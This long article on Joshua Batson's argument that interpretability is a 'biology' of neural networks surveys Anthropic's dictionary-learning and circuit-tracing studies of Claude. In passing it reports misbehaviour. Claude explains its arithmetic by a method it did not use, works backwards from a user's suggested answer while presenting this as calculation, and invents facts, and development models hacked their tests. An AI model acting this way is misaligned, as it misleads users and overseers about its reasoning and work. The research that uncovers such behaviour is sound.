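# Joshua Batson on interpretability as a biology of neural networks

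## Batson's path from mathematics and cell biology to language models

Joshua Batson is a mathematician who studies language models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He works in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding its internal parts and how they interact. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Batson argues that researchers should therefore study a trained model as biologists study a living thing, using instruments, experimenting on single cases, and finding one mechanism at a time. In *Interpretability*, an August 2026 lecture, he likened an untrained network to a physical system and a trained one to a biological system.

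Batson first trained in mathematics, a subject without experiments. His doctoral thesis, *Obstructions to slicing knots and splitting links* (2014), which he wrote at MIT under Peter Ozsváth, is about how closed loops tangle in space. One of its results gives a lower limit on how many times the loops of a link must pass through one another before they can be separated.

Batson then moved into biology, where he did computational work. "I spent seven years doing biology while doing the computer parts," he told the podcast What's Your Problem? in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), adding that colleagues kept him out of the laboratory after he left bacteria in a fridge for two weeks. At the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute, he worked on genomics and computational microscopy.

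### Cleaning an image with no clean example

Computational microscopy uses software to turn a microscope's raw output into a picture that the instrument could not produce by itself. Biologists need it when they push a microscope to its limits, for instance by filming very fast in very little light, so that each pixel is mostly noise. One remedy is to train a neural network on pairs of images of the same object. The first image is noisy and the second can be clean or noisy, but taking both is often impractical. Batson and Royer (2019) showed in *Noise2Self* how to train the network without a second image.

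Their idea is to hide a pixel and predict it from the pixels around it. A cell's structure extends over many pixels, so the surrounding pixels help predict what the hidden one should look like. If the noise is independent from one pixel to the next, they don't help predict the hidden pixel's noise. A network that learns to predict the hidden pixel well can therefore only be learning about the cell.

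The mathematics makes this exact. Let $x$ be the noisy measurement, $y$ the true signal and $f$ the denoising function. Divide the pixels into groups, and require that the output of $f$ within a group never depend on the input within that same group. Provided that the noise averages to zero and is independent between groups,

$$C(f) = T(f) + N$$

where $C(f)$ is the average squared distance between the output $f(x)$ and the noisy measurement $x$, $T(f)$ is the same average for the output and the true signal $y$, and $N$ is the same average for $x$ and $y$. Anyone can compute the left-hand side from noisy data alone. The first term on the right is the error that matters, and nobody can compute it without knowing $y$. The last term is the amount of noise, which is the same whatever $f$ does. So the function that minimises the left-hand side also minimises the true error. Without the restriction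 on $f$ the whole thing collapses, because a function that simply returns its input would score a perfect zero.

Batson and Royer first tried this on the median filter, a very simple tool that replaces each pixel with the median of a disc around it. The user has to choose the disc's radius. With the ordinary filter, the computable loss rises with the radius, so it doesn't help with that choice. When they used a "donut" version that leaves out the centre pixel, the loss was lowest at a radius of three, the same radius that minimized the true error.

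They then trained deep networks the same way. In a test on fluorescence microscopy, the raw images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 15.1 decibels (higher is better), and the best classical method reached 31.4. Two networks trained only on noisy images reached 32.8 and 33.7, compared with 34.5 and 34.4 when trained with clean targets. The gap was wider on ordinary photographs, where networks scored about 18.7 without clean targets and 21 to 22 with them. In all these tests, the experimenters had added the noise themselves, independently at each pixel, so the method's central assumption was guaranteed to hold.

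The same reasoning works for data other than images. A sequencing machine captures only a few thousand of the hundreds of thousands of messenger RNA molecules in a cell, and genes that are only slightly active show up as zeros. Batson and Royer split each cell's captured molecules at random into two sets and predicted one set from the other. For 2,730 bone marrow cells, they used the prediction loss to choose how many underlying patterns to keep, which was 17. This setting revealed the stem cell marker gene in cells with low levels of the markers for the two mature types, where too little correction had left it hidden.

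### An older comparison

By May 2024 Batson had co-written a large Anthropic study of Claude's internals with 25 others, and by 2025 he was leading the part of the interpretability team that traces how a model's internal parts connect. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads the team, had made the biological comparison before him, in a February 2023 talk titled *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Arguing against people who treat interpretability as either trivial or hopeless, Olah pointed out that nobody concludes from the difficulty of biology that cells must be impossible to understand. He made this remark in passing and built the talk on an analogy with software, in which a trained network is like a compiled program whose source code never existed and the researcher tries to recover something like that source code. An Anthropic job advertisement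 for the team uses both analogies, describing the work as "biology" or "neuroscience" done with "microscopes" that the team builds, or as decoding a binary program.

The slogan that models are "grown, not built" has a similar history. Batson used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 guest lecture at Stanford. In an essay of the same year, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Olah "is fond of saying" that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei compared the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. In his lecture, Batson described the architecture as a scaffold, the data as nutrients, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as the sun towards which the model grows.

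### Why single neurons are hard to read

To continue the words "How can I", a language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. Those vectors pass through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer adds its results to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks a high-scoring one, with a little randomness. It adds that token, perhaps "assist", to the text and repeats the computation to produce the next one.

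The numbers that appear along the way are the model's activations. Anthropic can record all of them, so in one sense what the model does is no mystery. Batson called this answer unsatisfying because it is "just math all the way through", and nobody can reason with it or use it to predict how the model will behave.

The neuron, a small unit that combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number, is a natural thing to study. This approach worked well for a while in networks that classify images. Olah described a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below, and curve detectors that researchers understood well enough to rebuild the circuit from scratch. Neurons in language models were harder to interpret. Batson showed his Stanford audience one that was active on computer code, some Chinese, mathematics and a passage about Socrates and hemlock. Training rewards a language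 model for predicting text, which doesn't require each neuron to have a single function.

The leading explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each concept a direction and most concepts are absent most of the time, the slight overlaps rarely interfere, and the network can store many more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Olah reported that a toy network represented five features in two dimensions when the features were rare enough. He called the evidence for superposition in large models only suggestive, and he thought much of the field's success would depend on finding a way around the problem.

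### Splitting activations into features

Anthropic used dictionary learning to get around this problem. The method starts from a guess, which Batson credits to neuroscience, that a model uses only a few of its many concepts at any one moment. If so, researchers should be able to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary of directions. Batson was already familiar with the idea, since he and Royer had listed learned dictionaries among the older methods for cleaning up images.

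Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study with 26 authors, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations out of features. With slightly simplified symbols, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ the attempt to rebuild it. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The number $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, gives the strength of feature $i$ on this particular input. The autoencoder computes it by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it comes out negative. Training then looks for the weights, directions and constants that minimise

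$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data and $\|\cdot\|$ the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges a price for every active feature in proportion to its strength, so a feature that does little for accuracy ends up at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets that price. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, closes a loophole, since otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the charge by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

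This loss looks rather like the one in *Noise2Self*, where a theorem tied the computable loss to the error of interest. Templeton and colleagues, however, wanted features that people could understand, and no equation connects that goal to $\mathcal{L}$. They called their objective a proxy and said they did not know how to tell whether they had struck the right balance between accuracy and sparsity.

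### The bridge

The study used activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. The team had previously found readable features in a toy model with a single layer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. The largest of the three dictionaries had 33,554,432 entries. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

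Batson and Amodei have both since spoken of finding some 30 million features. That figure is on the high side, because about 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that completing it with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had.

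The features that did work were much easier to interpret than neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict further activations. Its predictions were clearly more accurate for the features. The features also were not just copies of individual neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of those tested had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron earlier in the model.

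The feature that became famous responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and it was also active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Batson said in his lecture that it also activates on a mention of driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses the bridge.

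All this evidence is correlational, so Templeton and colleagues tested the feature's effect by holding it at ten times its highest natural value while the model answered ordinary questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then made a version with the feature turned up available online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Batson recalled on *What's Your Problem?* that when asked for a recipe, the model would suggest pasta the colour of a Pacific sunset.

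The stunt was also a fair test of the feature's label. The researchers had chosen the label by looking at the texts that activate the feature, and it still predicted what happened when they changed the feature in conversations where it would have been inactive. However, setting a feature to ten times its natural maximum is a crude intervention and shows little about what the feature does at ordinary strength. A subtler case was a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and turning it far down made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

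Batson was pleased with these results but also found "something very unsatisfying" in them. Finding a feature for the bridge does not explain how the words of a prompt activate it or how the model uses it afterwards. Batson compared the dictionary to a cross-section and told the Stanford students that "it just gives you the what", not the why or the how. His team next set out to trace how one feature activates another between the prompt and the answer, which led to the 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model".

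## The argument of 2025: trained models should be studied as organisms are

Batson's team published that paper in March 2025. During the spring and summer, he explained why its title contained the word "biology" in a lecture to Stanford students, on two podcasts, and in a film that Anthropic released in August. The comparison with evolution is clearest in the lecture, where the audience also challenged it. On the podcasts, talking to lawyers and general listeners, he said more about why anyone should look inside a model and what sort of explanation to expect.

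### A simple process and a complicated product

Batson told the Stanford students that interpretability stands to neural networks as biology stands to living things. Evolution produced the living things. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produced the networks. It measures the model's error on some text, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce that error fastest, makes the change and starts again. One step is

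$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of all the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets how far to move. Nothing in this line refers to grammar, rhyme or arithmetic. A model that can handle all three comes from repeating it over an enormous amount of text.

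Natural selection is also simple to state, but it works on whole populations through random variation, while gradient descent adjusts a single network in a calculated direction. These differences don't affect Batson's argument, which requires only "some process that gives rise to complexity", whose products people can then study to find out how they work.

Batson's picture of the model as a plant growing on a scaffold also suggests what a researcher can usefully examine. Engineers design the scaffold (the architecture) and can inspect every part of it, but before training it holds only random numbers, and Batson said that looking at it then tends not to be very interesting. He said the growth itself is something "you don't really have any access to", which leaves the finished plant, the trained model. He contrasted this approach with a series of papers on the "physics" of language models,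 which he described as treating a model during training as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time according to a rule. In this contrast, the physicist studies how the rule drives the change, while the biologist dissects the trained model.

In the August film, Batson and two colleagues, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, extended the comparison with evolution. Lindsey argued that having to predict the next word shaped the model, but that the model may have developed all sorts of intermediate goals and abstractions internally. Strad, a viewer who wrote about the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained the parallel by noting that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet people also want wealth and good looks. So knowing the training objective isn't enough to explain what goes on inside a finished model, just as a doctor can't learn how a kidney works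 from the theory of natural selection.

### "Evolved and ad hoc"

When Jacob Goldstein, the host of What's Your Problem?, asked about the title, Batson first answered that biology is "what it feels like to do this work". He described how biologists study an infection. They take out part of a virus and see whether it still infects people, or make part of a cell glow green and watch whether it lights up when a virus gets in. They are experimenting on an organism that evolution produced, and they piece together how it works without ever getting "some beautiful mathematical interpretation of it". Batson himself is a knot theorist whose best-known work in microscopy rests on a theorem.

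Goldstein suggested Batson meant that models are messy and hard to figure out. Batson added "and evolved and ad hoc", then discussed redundancy, the tendency of living things to have several ways of doing the same job. He gave the example of a man in England who, by his account, had lived an ordinary life even though a brain scan showed he was missing most of the interior of his brain. He said that with models, too, "you could just kick random parts out" and they would still get the job done somehow.

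The lecture gives a structural reason for some of this redundancy. A model's layers run in a fixed order for each token. If a fact sits in a late layer and the computation that needs it sits in an earlier one, the model can't use the two together without first outputting a token and running again. Some operations therefore have to exist in more than one place. Redundancy also makes experiments harder to interpret. If removing a part changes nothing, that part may still have been doing the work before a backup took over. Batson said that his team often has to overcorrect for this, and that in one experiment they turned a group of features down by twice its original activation.

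### Reasons to look inside

In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson discussed what makes a model a black box. With ordinary software, he said, an engineer wrote every line, so anyone who wants to know why the program did something can step through the code. He compared a model to a horse, which people train but did not design. If it stops mid-ride, they can ask why, but it "might whinny at you".

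He then separated two things people might want from the inside view, explanation and interpretation. An explanation makes sense to the listener. If Serena Williams misses a shot, the commentator may say that she was distracted or had an injury last week. An interpretation describes the physical process. It might say that her knee went out a little, she swung low, and certain muscle fibres contracted too slowly because they were short of fuel. The commentator's explanation may satisfy listeners and still have nothing to do with the cause. Language models are good at producing explanations of this kind. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the method taught in schools, but Batson's team found that it had used a different one. Interpretability, in his usage, aims at interpretation, even when the result is less pleasant to hear.

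Batson conceded that people can get by without interpretability by trying a model in many situations and making their best guess about the rest. But he objected that people learn little from trial and error about situations nobody has tried. He gave the example of willow bark, which people chewed for headaches. Chemists later identified the compound responsible, which let them manufacture it without growing trees and make other drugs like it. The bark contains salicin, and aspirin is a synthetic relative, which if anything helps his point. The example also shows how useful partial knowledge can be, since aspirin was on sale for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

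At Stanford, Batson gave the example of image generators, which used to draw hands with too many fingers. Developers fixed this without finding out why it happened. He worried that such fixes might only move the strange behavior to the edge of a model's abilities, where "it would all be seven fingers again" and where people can no longer check the answers and have already handed over the decisions.

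### Organs, cells and what gets lost

A biologist who wants to know how an organ works can break it into cells and study how they interact. Batson called this "the great reductionist strategy" and said that his team does the same with models, using features as the parts. Someone in the audience had objected that the method seemed to add a lot of complication. Batson agreed, but said the team had not found a way to do less work and still get parts people could interpret. He acknowledged that "you lose a lot when you do that", but the method makes it possible to say how the parts work. Unlike cells, which have membranes and are the same for anyone with a microscope, features depend on settings that the researchers choose. Batson claimed only that features are "a way to break apart the network" and did not insist that they are the right way.

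Another member of the audience then raised emergence, the idea that some properties of a complicated system appear only when all its parts are together. Language models seem to have such properties, so taking a model apart would destroy what made it interesting.

Batson answered that models differ from tissue. Cells are all roughly the same size and communicate sideways with their neighbours, while information in a model flows from input to output and the representations become more abstract along the way. The visual system works similarly, with cells that detect light, then edges and shapes, and finally one particular face. A high-level property can therefore show up as a single part of a model, and Batson's example was the feature for bugs in code.

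This is a decent answer for properties that the model represents somewhere. If it detects bugs in general, there may well be a place where it does so, and breaking the model up will not destroy that place. The answer doesn't cover properties of a process, such as a gradual shift in a model's behaviour as it works through a long text. Batson conceded that if a model behaves something like a dynamical system within its context, his team has no way to analyse it, and that understanding it might take much larger ensembles of features. This is a considerable exception, and it brings back the physicist's approach that he had set aside at the start of the lecture.

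He told the students that his team can see some non-trivial part of what is going on, though never the whole of it, on about 40 per cent of the prompts it tries. In the August film, the microscope was said to work about 20 per cent of the time. Both are spoken estimates, and they may not measure the same thing.

On the Lawfare podcast, Batson used the incompleteness of interpretability to support his comparison with biology. Asking whether researchers can solve interpretability, he said, is "like asking, have you solved biology". Nobody has, but biologists still answer particular questions, some of which matter a great deal. He expected interpretability researchers to do the same: to find which parts of the input caused a decision, where in training a tendency came from, and what happens if someone changes it. This is a fair reply to an all-or-nothing standard. It also makes the programme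 harder to fail, because researchers who never have to finish can always point to their latest result. The programme's worth then depends on whether it answers the questions that matter.

### Where a model is easier to study than a brain

Neural networks differ from organisms most clearly in how much an experimenter can do with them, and this difference favours Batson. When a student asked whether his team borrowed from research on real brains, he said that they took inspiration from optogenetics, a technique in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on and off, and that "our experimental setup is so much better than theirs". By his rough figures, neuroscientists might record 0.1 per cent of the neurons at a time resolution a thousand times too coarse. His team can study one "brain" a billion times, measuring everything and intervening anywhere. In the film, Ameisen likened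 this to having an electrode in every neuron and being able to change each one as precisely as the experimenter likes.

Being able to rerun a model matters as much as being able to see inside it. Batson and Frazier discussed judges, whose written reasons may leave out the real one, such as hunger. A judge or jury also can't unsee evidence that the court later excludes. Batson pointed out that with a model, one can delete the evidence, run the same model again on everything else, and see whether the decision changes. This test doesn't require looking inside the model.

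He thought these advantages explain the field's pace. Neuroscience is progressing slowly from worms to humans. He said his team had gone in two years from a one-layer toy model to tracing short prompts through one of Anthropic's small production models, and he thought nine months to a year of this progress would take ten years in most fields. Researchers still don't fully understand the models despite having complete access to them. Batson told Goldstein that the limits lie partly in the tools for looking inside the models and partly in people's ability to make sense of what the tools show.

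### Whether "grown" implies "biology"

Trained models are grown rather than designed, so there are no plans to read. That alone is not a reason to study them as organisms, because many undesigned things are not organisms. Nobody designed the weather, and forecasters study it with equations for air and heat rather than by looking, as biologists do, for parts that serve a function.

Biology can proceed by dissection because organisms have parts with jobs. A surgeon can say that the heart pumps blood without a theory of the whole body. Biologists' methods should carry over to neural networks if gradient descent also produces parts with jobs, but calling the networks "grown" doesn't show that it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the missing premise as a hypothesis: neural networks contain implicit explanations, which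 researchers can extract and understand. Support for it has to come from experiments. For instance, when Batson's team replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, the model named Sacramento as the capital instead of Austin. An arbitrary division of the network into parts would be unlikely to give such a clean result.

The advice to study the finished model follows even less directly from the comparison with biology, since biologists also study embryos and fossils. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher later at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that interpretability work can feel like inventing "the biology of neural networks". He had earlier warned on the podcast AXRP (2023) that some parts of a model might make sense only to someone who looked at it during training. He called these "weird vestigial organs", mechanisms that helped early on and stayed after a better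 algorithm replaced them. Nanda knew of no concrete example but said he would be very surprised if it never happened.

Researchers also have better access to a model's growth than Batson's plant comparison suggests. Developers can save copies of a model at any point in training, and anyone with modest resources can train small models repeatedly under different conditions. Biologists can do something comparable with bacteria but not with mammals. One of Batson's own examples shows why such work is needed. He told Goldstein about development versions of a model that picked up a bad habit of hacking their tests, and asked, "Where did that come from?" Dissection might show how the habit works, but it originated in training. By August 2026 Batson was saying that the field lacked a strong theory of how such structures arise.

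### The complexity objection

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) start from much the same picture of models as Batson but draw the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. The essay, published on 15 May 2025, responds to Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They see a model as a complex system with countless weak connections among a huge number of components. They argue that scientists, including biologists, understand such systems by starting at a high level. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

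The comparison to a molecule is a poor match for what Batson's team studies, because features already span many neurons. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead, also looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a similar experiment. The two sides disagree mainly about the next step, in which Batson tries to trace how one pattern causes another. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that single components reveal little. Batson takes the same robustness as a sign that he is looking at something like an organism. It does make his experiments harder, but geneticists continue to work despite the same problem with backup genes.

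Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large for simple explanations. A model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. Speaking to Goldstein a month later, Batson accepted that short explanations would not be enough. He said that people expect interpretability to provide simple explanations, but "if the thing is complicated, all the good explanations are complicated". The immune system, by his count, involves some two thousand genes and 150 types of cell, and no short account of it exists. His method also explains one answer to one prompt, which doesn't require compressing the whole model. He was hopeful, too, because some important questions are coarse, such as whether the model is solving a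 problem or working backwards from the answer that the user suggested, and his team could already see that difference clearly. Versions of Claude were also beginning to help read features.

Another of their arguments is based on how bad people are at explaining their own choices. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of an equally complex model. Batson's distinction between explanation and interpretation is a fairly good answer to this. The driver fails to explain the choice by introspection, but an interpretation comes from measuring the process, which is far easier to do in a model than in a driver.

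The essay then argues that the field's record is dismal. In one study, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, which disappeared when they used a different set of texts. A 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the question. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Batson has an answer to the concern about labour, since a person can start one of his team's traces in about a minute. His insistence on interventions partly answers the BERT case, because a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions about what happens when someone turns the feature off. Nothing he said in these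 talks answers the result on harmful intent, which concerns whether the tools are useful compared with simpler ones.

Batson's argument is most open to criticism on unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any simplified account of a model will leave out the long tail of odd situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise there. Batson's story about the fingers relies on the same idea. He wants to look inside models because ordinary testing misses what happens at the edge of their abilities, so by his own standard the microscope must work there. In 2025 it gave a partial view of the model's workings on fewer than half of the short prompts his team tried, and he offered no reason to think the strangest cases were among them.

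## The case studies of 2025 and what they showed about Claude

Most of the evidence for Batson's comparison with biology comes from two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation from prompt to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The findings are the work of the 27 people who wrote both papers, not of Batson alone. Jack Lindsey was lead author of the biology paper, and Batson was corresponding author of both.

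### How the team traces an answer

The two main components of a language model are attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace how one feature activates another, which the sparse autoencoders of 2024 couldn't show. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the feed-forward layers by predicting their outputs from their inputs, using features instead of neurons.

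If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

where $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the features at that layer and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of what the feed-forward layer will output. Training sets the matrices $W$, and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. As with the autoencoder, training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once.

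The sum on the right lets a feature contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Batson explained the advantage at Stanford. Sometimes a model outputs one word just because another appeared in its input. That link is already present at layer one, but the model has to carry it through all the remaining layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the link as one feature, while separate transcoders for each layer could represent it as dozens of features that relay the same information.

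The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. The team substitutes these features for the feed-forward neurons to make a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. These tests excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

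To study a particular prompt, the team adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, to those of the original. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it.

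Fixing the attention patterns makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. The total input to feature $t$, before the threshold, is

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The prompt's tokens and the error terms add to the sum in the same way. Each term becomes an arrow in the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm works back from the output and keeps the parts that influence it most. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained, and still leaves hundreds of nodes.

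People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the team turns groups of features up or down in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before measuring the results. Some of the effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how the team makes the change, so the team gives most weight to the effect on what Claude writes.

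### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph showed that it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, rather than recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together led to "Austin".

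Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals, but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the team turned down the features for naming a capital instead, Claude gave an answer that was not a capital. The team also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led it to answer "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led it to answer "Constantinople". The team had to activate the replacement features more strongly when they did not represent an American state.

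These swaps are better evidence than simply disrupting the model, because the team could predict which new answer each swap should produce. But Claude may combine the two-step reasoning with a simple association between words. The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, and Batson said the model answers "Austin" even to the garbled prompt "the capital of Dallas is".

### Adding 36 and 59

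Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out steps. To see how, the team recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features responded to numbers in a certain range and others to numbers with a certain last digit.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit. A feature for a second number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues call the latter a "lookup table" feature, since the model has in effect memorised that such a sum ends in 5. A second path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. Together, the two paths lead Claude to 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

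When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of this procedure in the graph. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but developed a separate way of doing the sums as it was trained to make correct predictions.

The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. One case was a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted nearly 39 minutes. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed to 1998.

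Batson called this reuse "a pretty moving example". It strongly supports the view that training produces parts with functions, because a part that adds 6 and 9 in sums, tables and citations is more like an organ than a memorised answer would be. The team still doesn't know how Claude recognises that a citation requires addition.

### Plans and diagnoses

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected Claude to write rhymes without planning, going word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line began. The rabbit features then affected the words leading up to the rhyme, including "like".

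When the team suppressed the rabbit features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. The change had an effect only when made at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended its line with the word the team had inserted 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. They don't know whether Claude had no plan in the others or had one that the transcoder failed to capture.

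In the medical case, the prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggests visual disturbances. These are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention. The graph showed features for the patient's condition, above all her pregnancy and blood pressure, activating pre-eclampsia features, which then activated features for its other symptoms. Weaker features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

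So Claude's second choice was a sensible alternative that had already appeared in the graph. But this was a textbook case with an obvious diagnosis. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Claude sensibly asked about chest pain, but the team couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the possible diagnoses at all.

### Refusals, hints and languages

The same method helped explain why Claude sometimes invents facts. The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. They had made him up, and Claude correctly said it could find no record of him. The graph suggested that features for being unable to answer are on by default when Claude acts as an assistant, and that recognising a name suppresses them. When the researchers turned up features for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess. The same mechanism seemed to cause an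 error they had not induced, in which Claude recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write. Turning down the known-answer features eventually made Claude decline to answer.

In another case, the team asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude can't easily calculate that cosine. It wrote that the value was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer. Claude had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a step in the calculation.

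Claude also uses many of the same features in different languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

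### Bananas and the book

The March papers treated attention as fixed, so they couldn't explain why a model looked at one token rather than another. In July, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, began to fill this gap. Batson was again one of the authors. A model has many attention heads, units that each decide how much one token should draw on another. A head's score for a pair of tokens is

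$$S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i\,k_j\left(u_i^{\top} W u_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

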